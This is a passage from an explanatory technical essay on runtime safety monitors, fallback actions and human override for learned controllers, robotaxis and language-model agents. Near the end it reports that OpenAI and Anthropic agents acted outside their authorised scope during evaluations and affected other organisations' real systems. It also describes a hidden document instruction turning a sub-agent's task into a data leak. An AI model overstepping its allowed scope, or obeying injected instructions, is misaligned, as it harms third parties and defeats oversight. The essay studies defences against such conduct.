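Without the monitor, the cart and the quadrotor also strayed two to three times as far from their target positions. Haroon and colleagues describe this as removing the monitor, but they appear to have compared agents trained with it to agents trained without it. The comparison is therefore evidence that a monitor can help an agent learn, but it doesn't test whether the agent comes to depend on the monitor.

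In another comparison, the researchers replaced the monitor's override with only a penalty, and the quadrotor exceeded the tilt limit in 35 per cent of steps. For the agents with the override, they list zero violations "by construction", a figure they deduced rather than measured. They acknowledge in an appendix that the stability proof applies to simplified linear equations and does not by itself guarantee that the tilt stays below the limit.

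### Simplex around neural networks on real machines

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put neural controllers behind a monitor on two physical machines. Each network ran in a separate part of the computer from the monitor and the backup controller, so that a crash or cyber-attack on the network's side could not disable them.

The first machine balanced a rod on the end of a rotating arm. Its monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds. An index of 1 marked the limit of the states from which the backup could certainly recover. The backup took over from the network at 1 and returned control once the index fell below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup restored its balance.

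A single bad command could in principle carry the rod from inside the envelope to a state beyond recovery. To rule this out, the monitor would have to check the predicted next state, as the one-step test for the car does. Nesti and colleagues left out this check to save computing time. They considered the envelope cautious enough, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the network not issuing such a command, although the fifth premise is supposed to remove that dependence. Timing was also tight, because the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

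The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about 2 metres wide. Its monitor capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and at 1 metre per second closer in, and stopped the rover when it was very close. The network never commanded more than 1 metre per second, so the caps had no effect in normal driving. The rover behaved well, so the researchers had to create dangerous situations themselves.

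Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, which triggered a stop within a tenth of a second of detection. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave between the walls, and the monitor repeatedly had to slow it down, but it reached the end without a stop. The researchers think the rover weaved because the network had never trained at such speeds. If so, doubling the commands put the network in unfamiliar states, where it made further errors and the monitor had to intervene more often. The limits held in the runs the researchers describe, but they don't report failure rates.

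### Learned pilots in the X-62A

Learned controllers have also flown a full-sized fighter, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Agents from an air-combat programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, first flew it in December 2022 (*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In mock dogfights with a human pilot in another F-16, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

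Two pilots sat in the X-62A during these fights but never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Flying magazine adds that the agents kept to all the training rules. By the reasoning applied earlier to Auto GCAS, 21 flights without a forced takeover support a takeover rate below about one flight in seven. This figure does not measure how often the aircraft's automatic safety system disconnected an agent, which we would need to know to judge how hard the agents pressed against their limits.

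The design of that safety system meant a team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Runtime assurance is meant to make such quick updates possible. The programme manager told reporters that the purpose was to find a way to test such agents safely (Defense One, 2024). The flights, which had pilots on board, are therefore evidence about supervised testing and not about unattended service.

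A safety filter flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky (2026)* describes 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the filter passed all of them. But a human was the primary controller in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions (2024)* describes a simulation of the X-62A in which a similar filter constrained a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and steered the aircraft away from another aircraft.

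### Filters around robot policies

Vision-language-action policies, the networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, usually learn by copying human demonstrations. A filter can disrupt such a policy by moving the robot into a position that no demonstration included. Suppose a robot arm has learned to reach straight for a cup, and the filter pushes it sideways around a bottle. The policy may respond badly from the new position and fail the task, even though nothing has collided.

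Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tried to solve this with more varied demonstrations. People demonstrated each task along curved paths or paths shifted left or right, without any obstacles. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same. In another version, they placed obstacles in the way and demonstrated several ways around them.

Huang and colleagues also show when such data should help. Let D be a measure of how much two collections of states differ, from 0 for identical collections to 2 for collections with nothing in common. If a share β of the demonstrations is varied and the rest are ordinary, then

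D(training, filtered) ≤ (1 − β)·D(ordinary, filtered) + β·D(varied, filtered)

where "filtered" means the states that the robot visits with the filter on. If the two distances on the right are 1.6 and 1.0, an equal mixture brings the difference down to 1.3 or less. The method helps if the varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered states than the ordinary ones are. Nobody can check this beforehand, because the filtered states depend on the finished policy, the filter and the surroundings.

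The researchers tested the method on a real Franka arm with obstacles in its path. The nominal policies completed the task without a collision in 0 per cent of runs, and the method raised this to as much as 90 per cent. Measuring safety and task success together is useful because a robot that stopped in front of every obstacle would avoid collisions but fail its task.

A learned controller can still complete its task behind a safety filter. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards (2026)* describes a filter that protects several segments of the arm, more than simpler filters do. It reduced collisions without significantly reducing task success, and also ran on a small physical arm near a moving hazard. However, it depends on a vision-language model to name the hazard and a second network to find it in the image.

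The filter in *Your Model Already Knows (2026)* must exclude the object the robot is meant to pick up from its list of obstacles, because the robot has to touch it. It identifies this object from the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of the image influence the next action. This avoids a separate model, but if the policy attends to the wrong object, the filter excludes that object from the list. The limit therefore changes with the internal state of the policy it is supposed to restrain, so the fifth premise fails by design.

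In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, learned filters given the exact state of the scene preserved more task success than filters working from images, with similar or fewer collisions. Current robot filters are therefore weak partly because of what they can perceive, which better demonstrations for the policy would not fix.

### Faults that researchers created and faults that arose

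The table compares the studies that put a learned controller behind a limit and published results for it.

| Study | What was learned | What went wrong | Did the limit hold? | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | Balancing and docking | The agents' own unsafe commands | Assumed while the monitor was on | In one set-up, docking fell from 92% to 34% when the monitor was off |
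| Zhang and colleagues | The task and the filter | The controller's own unsafe actions; injected pushes | In 99.95% of humanoid walking runs and 85% with pushes | 3% of the score when walking, about 35% with pushes |
| Haroon and colleagues | Commands and their timing | The agents' own unsafe commands; injected changes in mass and outside forces | Yes, by deduction | Intervals 37% shorter with a lighter cart-pole |
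| Nesti and colleagues | Balancing and corridor driving | Injected push, thrown box and doubled speed | Yes, in the runs described | Slower driving and a stop |
| X-62A flights | Air combat | No forced takeover | Training rules kept, according to Flying | Not measured here |
| Huang and colleagues | Handling objects | Obstacles placed in the arm's path | In up to 90% of runs, together with task success | At least 10% of runs failed or were unsafe |

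Researchers deliberately created most of the faults on physical machines. Throwing a box is a fair test of whether the monitor reacts in time, but not of how it handles faults nobody anticipated. Nobody planned the unsafe commands in the simulations, so they were more like faults in service. But the simulated machine usually matched the monitor's model closely, so these commands did little to test that model.

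In one experiment, Haroon and colleagues ran a learned controller on a simulated cart and pole that were 30 per cent lighter than in the monitor's model. The monitor intervened in 14 per cent of steps, compared with about 0.04 per cent normally, but every run finished safely. Engineers could record the intervention rate in service and treat a sudden rise as a warning that the machine no longer matches its model. This would not have helped the car on the wet road, where the very first intervention fails.

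## Fallback actions and human override

When a monitor intervenes, the machine still has to do something, and that action can also cause harm. The sixth premise of the argument for runtime limits is that this fallback action is safe.

A road vehicle's fallback is usually meant to reach a minimal-risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk remains, and how much depends on where the vehicle stops and how it gets there.

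An automatic fallback begins when the machine's own monitor detects that a limit is close or a part has failed. A higher node has a wider view and can override a lower one, as when the vehicle node in 4D/RCS sends E-stop to the driving subsystem. The higher node may have information about a closed road that the lower one cannot detect, but it needs a working link to pass this on. A person who overrides the machine can also consider harms that no designer listed, but needs time to notice and understand the problem.

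### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the collision for Cruise, reported in 2024 that the software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and had lost track of the woman's position. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the lane. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would have investigated before driving on. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision.

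Parking at the kerb was a safe end state, but the car caused harm on the way there. The implicit envelopes described earlier require the whole backup manoeuvre to stay within the rules, which here meant knowing that nobody was under the car. The car's model of its surroundings was wrong, so the fourth premise failed, and the sixth failed as a result. Staying put needs much less information than driving to the kerb, which is a good reason to prefer it after any collision the car cannot fully interpret.

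After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane almost immediately and at first stayed there, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. But Waymo has also told the US Senate that its cars should pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms the move, so the car's own perception still has to rule out the risk of dragging someone, as the Cruise car did.

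No single fallback suits every situation:

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Slow street, or a person close to the car | Motorway, level crossing, route of an ambulance |
| Pull over | Clear path to an empty kerb | Person under the car, cyclist alongside, faulty steering |
| Hand control to a person | Plenty of time, attentive person | Collision seconds away, distracted person |

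### The Uber collision in Tempe

The fallback can also come too late because its designers delayed it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact.

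Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second after it detected a hazard, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian. The software used emergency braking only when it could prevent a collision altogether, so it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

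A rough calculation shows how much that one-second delay could affect the impact speed. At 19 metres per second, about the car's speed, a car travels 22.8 metres in 1.2 seconds. If the car had braked at once at 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been √(19² − 2 × 7 × 22.8), or about 6.5 metres per second (15 miles per hour). If it had braked equally hard one second later, its speed at impact would have been 17.5 metres per second (39 miles per hour). Real brakes take time to build up force, so the actual difference would have been smaller.

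Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have acted as a separate backup, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed its system to share the brakes with other software. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

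The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber later removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on.

### Why people weaken limits

The developers' worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash behind it. Suppose that a detected object is a real hazard with probability p, that failing to brake for a real hazard does harm M, and that braking for nothing does harm F. Braking is then the better choice if

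p·M > (1 − p)·F, and therefore p > F / (F + M)

If a missed hazard is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above 0.1 per cent. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 borderline stops would be false alarms, so passengers would think the car was faulty even though the setting was correct.

Testing makes the pressure worse, because false alarms show up much sooner than missed hazards. Suppose a car brakes unnecessarily once in 10 hours and meets a real hazard that only the monitor would catch once in 1,000 hours. In 500 hours of testing, the team sees about 50 false stops and has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none of those hazards. If the team then makes the monitor less sensitive, the ride improves and nothing bad happens for a long time.

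Engineers have better options than a delay. A more accurate sensor reduces both kinds of error. A milder first response, such as easing off the throttle, lowers F, so the car can respond to weaker evidence and reserve hard braking for stronger evidence. The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with the same problem by measuring which recoveries pilots would consider a nuisance.

### What a remote supervisor can do in time

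Robotaxi companies no longer put an operator in every car, but they keep people in remote centres. Under remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. If the person steers and brakes remotely, this is called remote driving. Most companies say they use only remote assistance.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists average one-way delays in these links of about 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that disclosed them. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard gives a figure for remote assistance.

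In remote assistance, the person takes longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers less than 4 metres during a 250-millisecond signal delay, but 75 metres if the person takes five seconds to reply. A remote agent therefore cannot prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo relies entirely on the car to do so.

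Some companies also plan for a human agent who never answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, requires that a missing reply not affect safety. If no reply came, the lorry would carry out a manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. The agent can still help, but the fallback does not depend on them.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio is possible because agents do not watch the cars continuously and return to a shared pool after answering each request. It also depends on the cars rarely needing help at the same time.

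Suppose an answer takes half a minute of an agent's time. Seventy agents can then give 140 answers a minute, far more than the 50 a minute that 3,000 cars would need if each made one request an hour. (These rates are invented, because all seven companies that the senator's office questioned refused to say how often people intervene.) Now suppose that 800 cars are in an area where every traffic light has failed, and each car needs another answer one minute after it drives on from the last. If there are N cars and the agents can give μ answers a minute, the wait in the queue settles at

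W = N/μ − driving time between requests − time to answer

which is 800/140 − 1 − 0.5, or about 4.2 minutes at every light. If the cars needed help only once every ten minutes, W would be negative, which means that there would be no lasting queue. A moderate rise in requests can therefore turn a system with hardly any delay into one where most of the cars are standing still.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

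On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests came in a spike, and the backlog left some cars standing in already congested streets.

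Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's transport regulator. The cars coped for the first few hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark lights.

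The city's account focuses on the cars that did not move in time. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to have the cars taken off the road.

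Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. SFMTA concedes that it cannot use its records to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut itself. Still, nobody disputes the cause of the backlog. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to both the cars and emergency workers, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

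So the queue disabled two forms of human override at once, the agents who could release a waiting car and the hotline that could get it moved. The power cut was a common-cause failure for the whole fleet. Waymo designed its cars to pull over if they lose a stable connection, but a car that was still connected and got no answer waited where it was. Although stopping for confirmation was a cautious choice for one car at one junction, it was a poor choice when hundreds of cars did it on the routes that ambulances needed.

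According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving them in a particular order. A higher node with a view of the whole fleet could do that, but it is hard for an agent who deals with one car at a time.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. In the queue formula, this lengthens the driving time between requests, which is the most effective change short of hiring hundreds of agents. The change also relaxes a safety check because the check had become a nuisance. Waymo has better grounds for this, after thousands of successful crossings, than Uber had for its delay, but it has not published how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection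 the check provided.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, linked an on-board monitor to a remote control centre. They developed the system for a parcel van that drives itself to meet the postman between delivery rounds.

The monitor checks two rules: the van must not hit a stationary obstacle, and it may drive only while its camera images are valid. For the obstacle rule, the monitor uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a "clear zone" around it, adds a wider "focus zone", and looks for LiDAR points inside them. For the camera rule, it measures how sharp the image is. If the van breaks either rule, a mode controller triggers an emergency stop.

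The van has five driving modes:

- **Fully autonomous driving** has no restrictions on the driving function and uses the larger safe zone.
- **Limited autonomous driving** lowers the speed and uses a smaller safe zone.
- **Remote manual driving** gives control to a person in the control centre.
- **In-place manual driving** gives control to a person in the van.
- **Emergency stop** applies the brakes, and only a person can release them.

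In the planned scenario, the van stops because the road narrows and the kerbs fall inside its safe zone. The remote driver looks at the sensor data and selects limited autonomous driving, and the van drives through slowly. The driver has relaxed the limit, but the lower speed compensates by shortening the stopping distance. A van that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 3.1 metres to stop from 20 kilometres per hour and 0.8 metres from 10. Uber's delay relaxed a limit without a compensating reduction in speed.

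The researchers tested parts of the scenario with a model car indoors and with a full-sized vehicle on a test track. On the track, they drove the vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at roughly 5 to 20 kilometres per hour and adjusted the safe zone until it always stopped at least 1 metre short. They also filtered out stray LiDAR points, after which the vehicle drove several laps without a needless stop. They tested the camera check by holding a cloth in front of the lens.

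These tests show that the parts work together at low speed. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative and do not report the number of runs, the failure rate or human response times. They did not run the full scenario on the track or test moving obstacles, although the scenario includes children running into the road. They also tuned the monitor on the same kind of run they used to judge it. A filter that removes stray points could also remove a real object, and they did not measure how often.

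The rule that only a person can release the emergency stop is a latch, like those described earlier for backup controllers. It prevents a repeat of the Cruise accident if the person looks before releasing the brakes. But in a large fleet of such vans, the control centre would have to handle every stop, and a widespread disturbance would create a queue like the one in San Francisco.

### Who should have the last word

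Designers disagree about whether a person should be able to override an automatic limit. In normal operation, an Airbus's flight controls prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits however hard they pull, while a Boeing 777's controls resist but still allow pilots to exceed the limits by applying enough force.

The best argument for human override is that a limit covers only the harms its designers listed and the facts its sensors report. The pilots of the 737 MAX were right about their aircraft when MCAS was acting on false sensor data. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a dive of some 30,000 feet at about 5 g, roughly twice what Airbus software allows. A strict limit might have prevented the recovery, though supporters of such limits reply that it would probably have prevented the dive. A person can also be held accountable for a decision afterwards. In an emergency,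 a firefighter should be able to move a robotaxi off a hose even if its software would keep it there.

The best argument for an automatic limit is that its safety guarantee no longer holds once a person overrides it, because nobody has verified people either. If a person can switch off the limit, the system is only as safe as that person's judgement at that moment. The F-16 student pilot whom Auto GCAS rescued, for example, was unconscious, and the Uber operator was looking at a phone.

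Even an attentive person can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as preliminary. Companies say that their cars can reject bad advice, but here the advice concerned the very point on which the software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The software also had a poor record with school buses, and Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update it.

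To decide whether the person or the limit should prevail on a given machine, its designers would need to know which is usually right when the two disagree, and how bad each kind of mistake is. How well either performs in ordinary operation matters little, because then they agree. Robotaxi companies could collect this evidence from their logs, but they do not even publish how often people intervene. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together.

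A designer can also set different rules for different commands, for example by letting either the person or the automatic limit stop the machine but requiring both to agree before it moves. The automatic limit would then still block a person's unsafe order to go. This rule would not have helped in Austin, where the car accepted the agent's answer, and it would have made the San Francisco queue worse, because cars would have needed agreement more often.

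Another approach is to set a separate envelope for the person's commands. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey describes remote operators who can drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool, never used outside training, for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. At these speeds, a car travels no more than about two metres during a half-second delay, so a person can clear a blocked lane with little risk of a serious collision. The cap does not make every movement safe, since the Cruise car caused harm at less than 8 miles per hour.

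### The supervisory function in EU law

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) writes a similar compromise into law for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts. It does not cover ordinary road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely, though not continuously. It must give that person a full and accurate view of its operation, movement and position, and alert them to present or impending danger that requires them to intervene.

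The supervisor may only use this function to remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor can do so only when they can see the area where the machine travels and works, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are working.

If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not operate. A warehouse forklift that loses the link must therefore stand still, which is usually harmless. The manufacturer still has to consider where the forklift might stop, since it could block a fire exit or end up under a raised load. The regulation, as corrected, applies from 20 January 2027.

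## Limits on language-model planners and software agents

When a robot policy outputs joint movements, a monitor can compare them with numerical limits. A language model in the upper node of a hierarchy may instead output "search the lake first", a page of control code, or a request to delete a folder. The section node in 4D/RCS accepted 14 named commands, but a language model can issue any sentence. Many of the resulting harms depend on meaning, as with the robot's error involving the wrong medicine.

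A software agent is a language model that acts by calling other programs, known as tools, such as an email client or a database. Braking can still help at many points as a car approaches a wall, but a single tool call can delete a folder with no intermediate state in which to intervene. The monitor therefore has to check each call before it runs.

When a gate can refuse a software agent's calls, each call is a controllable event in Ramadge and Wonham's terms. What happens after a call runs, such as a stranger reading an email the agent sent, is uncontrollable. The gate can therefore enforce any rule about which calls may run, and the hard part is writing the right rule. When a language model directs a physical machine, engineers can still put an ordinary envelope underneath the model, based on physical limits such as braking distance.

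### A drone swarm with a language-model planner

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a search-and-rescue swarm that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to interpret clues. When a drone's camera finds an object, the model judges whether it belongs to the missing person and where to search next. Such judgements can be inconsistent. In one example, a model gave opposite answers to two queries about whether a damaged blue bicycle mattered in the search for the rider of a red one.

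An envelope beneath the planner sets a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from home, forbidden and permitted zones, and a battery reserve. No plan may override these limits, whatever justification the model generates. A small program can check them all without reading the model's text. The planner is also too slow to enforce them itself. Each stage of its reasoning took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five stages that follow a clue take roughly two and a half to four minutes. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 2 kilometres in that time.

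The design also has guardrails at the planning level. The system assigns a probability to each search strategy, and if one clearly leads, a drone needs human approval to switch away from it. This protection is weaker because the model's own ratings of clues change the probabilities. A clue that supports a strategy with probability P raises it to

P_new = (1 + γ)P / (1 + γP)

where γ is 0.8 if all the ratings behind the clue are "high". In one of the researchers' examples, searching the region around the last known position has a probability of 65 per cent and searching the waterways has 12 per cent. Three clues that the model wrongly linked to water would change these to 41 and 44 per cent. Unless a human rejected the clues, the drones could then search the water and merely notify the operator. They still could not fly below the minimum altitude.

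Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with seven types of missing person, 20 clues and three locations. They report that it behaved as expected, and in one run the drones found a lost child beside a lake. The simulation left out take-off and collision avoidance, and the researchers do not report how often the envelope intervened or whether it was breached.

### Safety kernels in self-driving laboratories

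In a self-driving laboratory, software plans experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026) warns that a model can write a correctly formed command that is physically dangerous. Its design puts a safety kernel, a small trusted program, between the planner and the equipment. Each request goes through these steps:

1. The kernel records the request and locks the equipment involved, so that no other process can use it.
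2. It simulates the whole change, including the states on the way to the target.
3. It checks the simulated path against limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure.
4. If the path passes, the kernel sends the commands and aborts if the sensors depart too far from the prediction.
5. It confirms the final state and releases the equipment.

A safety filter on separate hardware then corrects individual commands to the motors, heaters and pumps.

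In one example, the planner proposes injecting all of a catalyst at once. The kernel rejects this because the simulation predicts that the temperature would reach 300 °C, and the planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Suppose the reaction releases 180 kilojoules and the cooling system can remove 150 watts. The reaction would produce an average of 3,000 watts if it finished in one minute, but 100 watts if it were spread over 30 minutes, which the cooling system can handle. The kernel has to limit the injection because the heat release can't be controlled once the catalyst is in the reactor.

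The example illustrates the design but does not show how often the kernel catches dangerous commands. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) still describes Safe-SDL as a proposed gate and lists systematic hardware and safety validation as future work.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics experiment at Duke University in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own control code for a real apparatus that traps charged atoms and molecules. A filter first runs each script in a simulator on a separate computer and compares every frequency, voltage and pulse with bounds the operator has set for each device. If all are within bounds, the filter issues a single-use permit valid only for that exact script. If the script uses a device without bounds, the filter blocks it and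 refers it to a person. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

The agent built a full set of calibration routines with this filter in place, so the bounds allowed useful work. The bounds protect only the apparatus, and the filter does not check whether an experiment makes sense. The simulator also assumes a single result for each measurement. If a script chooses between two actions after each of 20 measurements, it has more than a million possible paths, but the simulator checks only one. The filter rejects scripts in which it detects such branching, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss some. They attacked their own system with 1,932 test scripts to find the limits of its protection and what to strengthen next.

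Other laboratory systems limit which commands an agent can use or check commands before they run. In *PUDA* (2026), the agent chooses named commands and their parameters, while human-reviewed driver code controls the hardware. The gate in *LabEvolver* (2026) checks that a command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically feasible. For example, it stops a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. *APEXA* (2026) describes five fixed checks, including a speed limit, that run before any motor command at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. Its safety tests use four language models but only a simulated motor controller.

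### Verification gates for teams of robots

A command can be safe for one robot but conflict with what another robot is doing. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a shared record of tasks, robots and reserved resources. A language model or any other planner may propose a change to this record, but a gate accepts the change only if it passes six checks. These cover task order, robot capabilities, energy, timing, the use of shared resources, and the boundary around work that a repair must not disturb.

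For energy, the gate requires that

energy to travel + energy for the task + reserve ≤ energy remaining

If a robot has 40 per cent of its charge left but needs 12 per cent to reach a task, 15 per cent to do it and 15 per cent in reserve, the gate rejects the assignment because the total is 42 per cent.

In 30 simulated runs of a medium-sized construction mission, the full system made no invalid assignments, compared with an average of 26.7 per run without the gate. Completion scores after a safety audit were 92 per cent with the gate and 90 per cent without it, so the gate did not reduce useful progress. The audit looked for the kinds of error that the gate checks, which partly explains why the full system made none. Tang and colleagues designed the gate for proposals from language models, among other sources, but name no language model in their tests.

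On a large mission with 20 robots, the system took 316 seconds of computing in total, compared with just over one second for simple methods of assigning tasks. The simulation left collision avoidance to lower levels, where each robot would need its own envelope.

### Rules checked before each tool call

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope during evaluations and affected other organisations' real systems.

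A tool call usually has a name and a few fields, so a small program can check it much as a monitor checks a speed command. If a software agent handling a shop's customer service tries to issue a refund, the program might require that the order belongs to the customer and that the total refunded does not exceed the price. The program has to look these facts up in the database itself, because the agent may report them incorrectly.

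The facts can also change between the check and the action. If two agents each request a 60-euro refund on a 100-euro order, both requests can pass before either payment appears in the database. The gate can prevent this by locking the order until the first payment is complete. Blocking an action after every change would be too strict, because many changes don't affect it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses paired test scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an action from those that don't.

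The fallback for a forbidden call is usually to do nothing, which is often harmless but can leave a task half finished. If an agent has cancelled a passenger's old flight and the gate then blocks the booking of a new one, the passenger has no flight. A better gate would check both steps before allowing the first.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that gates of this kind can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. A forbidden change can damage the database without producing an error message, and the agent may be unable to repair the damage. The gate blocks the change, so the agent can still complete the task.

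*NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into rules that then run without a model. For an airline's customer-service policy, it made 40 model calls in advance and produced ten rules. Using a second language model to check the agent's actions as they occurred took 347 calls, and task success did not differ significantly between the two methods. With the fixed rules, the agent succeeded in only 47.6 per cent of single attempts, so enforcing the policy did not make it reliable at its tasks.

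A translated rule can still be wrong. *LabGuard* (2026) converts laboratory rules into runtime monitors. A monitor for a ban on mixing a substance with sodium hypochlorite has to treat a bottle labelled "bleach" as probably containing it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out more generally that a rule can give the same answer every time without being correct or complete. Zheng and colleagues therefore want language models to draft such specifications but not to approve them.

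Rules can also block too much. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. At that rate, users would have the same reason to switch off the monitor as the pilots who feared unnecessary pull-ups.

A gate on tool calls may detect only that the agent is trying to run a script, not what the script will do. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where it can check each attempt to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. With 32 rules, this added 1.9 per cent to the running time of a recorded series of agent actions. With 100 rules, it added less than 8.4 per cent, even in a more demanding test.

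### Permissions that may only narrow

An agent often gives part of its work to sub-agents, and each of them needs some permissions. If a sub-agent inherits everything its parent may do, an instruction hidden in a document can turn a simple formatting job into a data leak. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, prevent this with a rule that a child's permissions must lie within its parent's:

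permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent) ⊆ … ⊆ permissions(root)

Trusted software sets the root permissions from the user's request. After that, no agent in the tree can gain a permission that the user's task did not include.

The tree below takes their example, in which a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and adds an archivist and limits on further delegation for illustration.

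| Agent | Parent | Permitted operations | Permitted destinations | Levels it may delegate |
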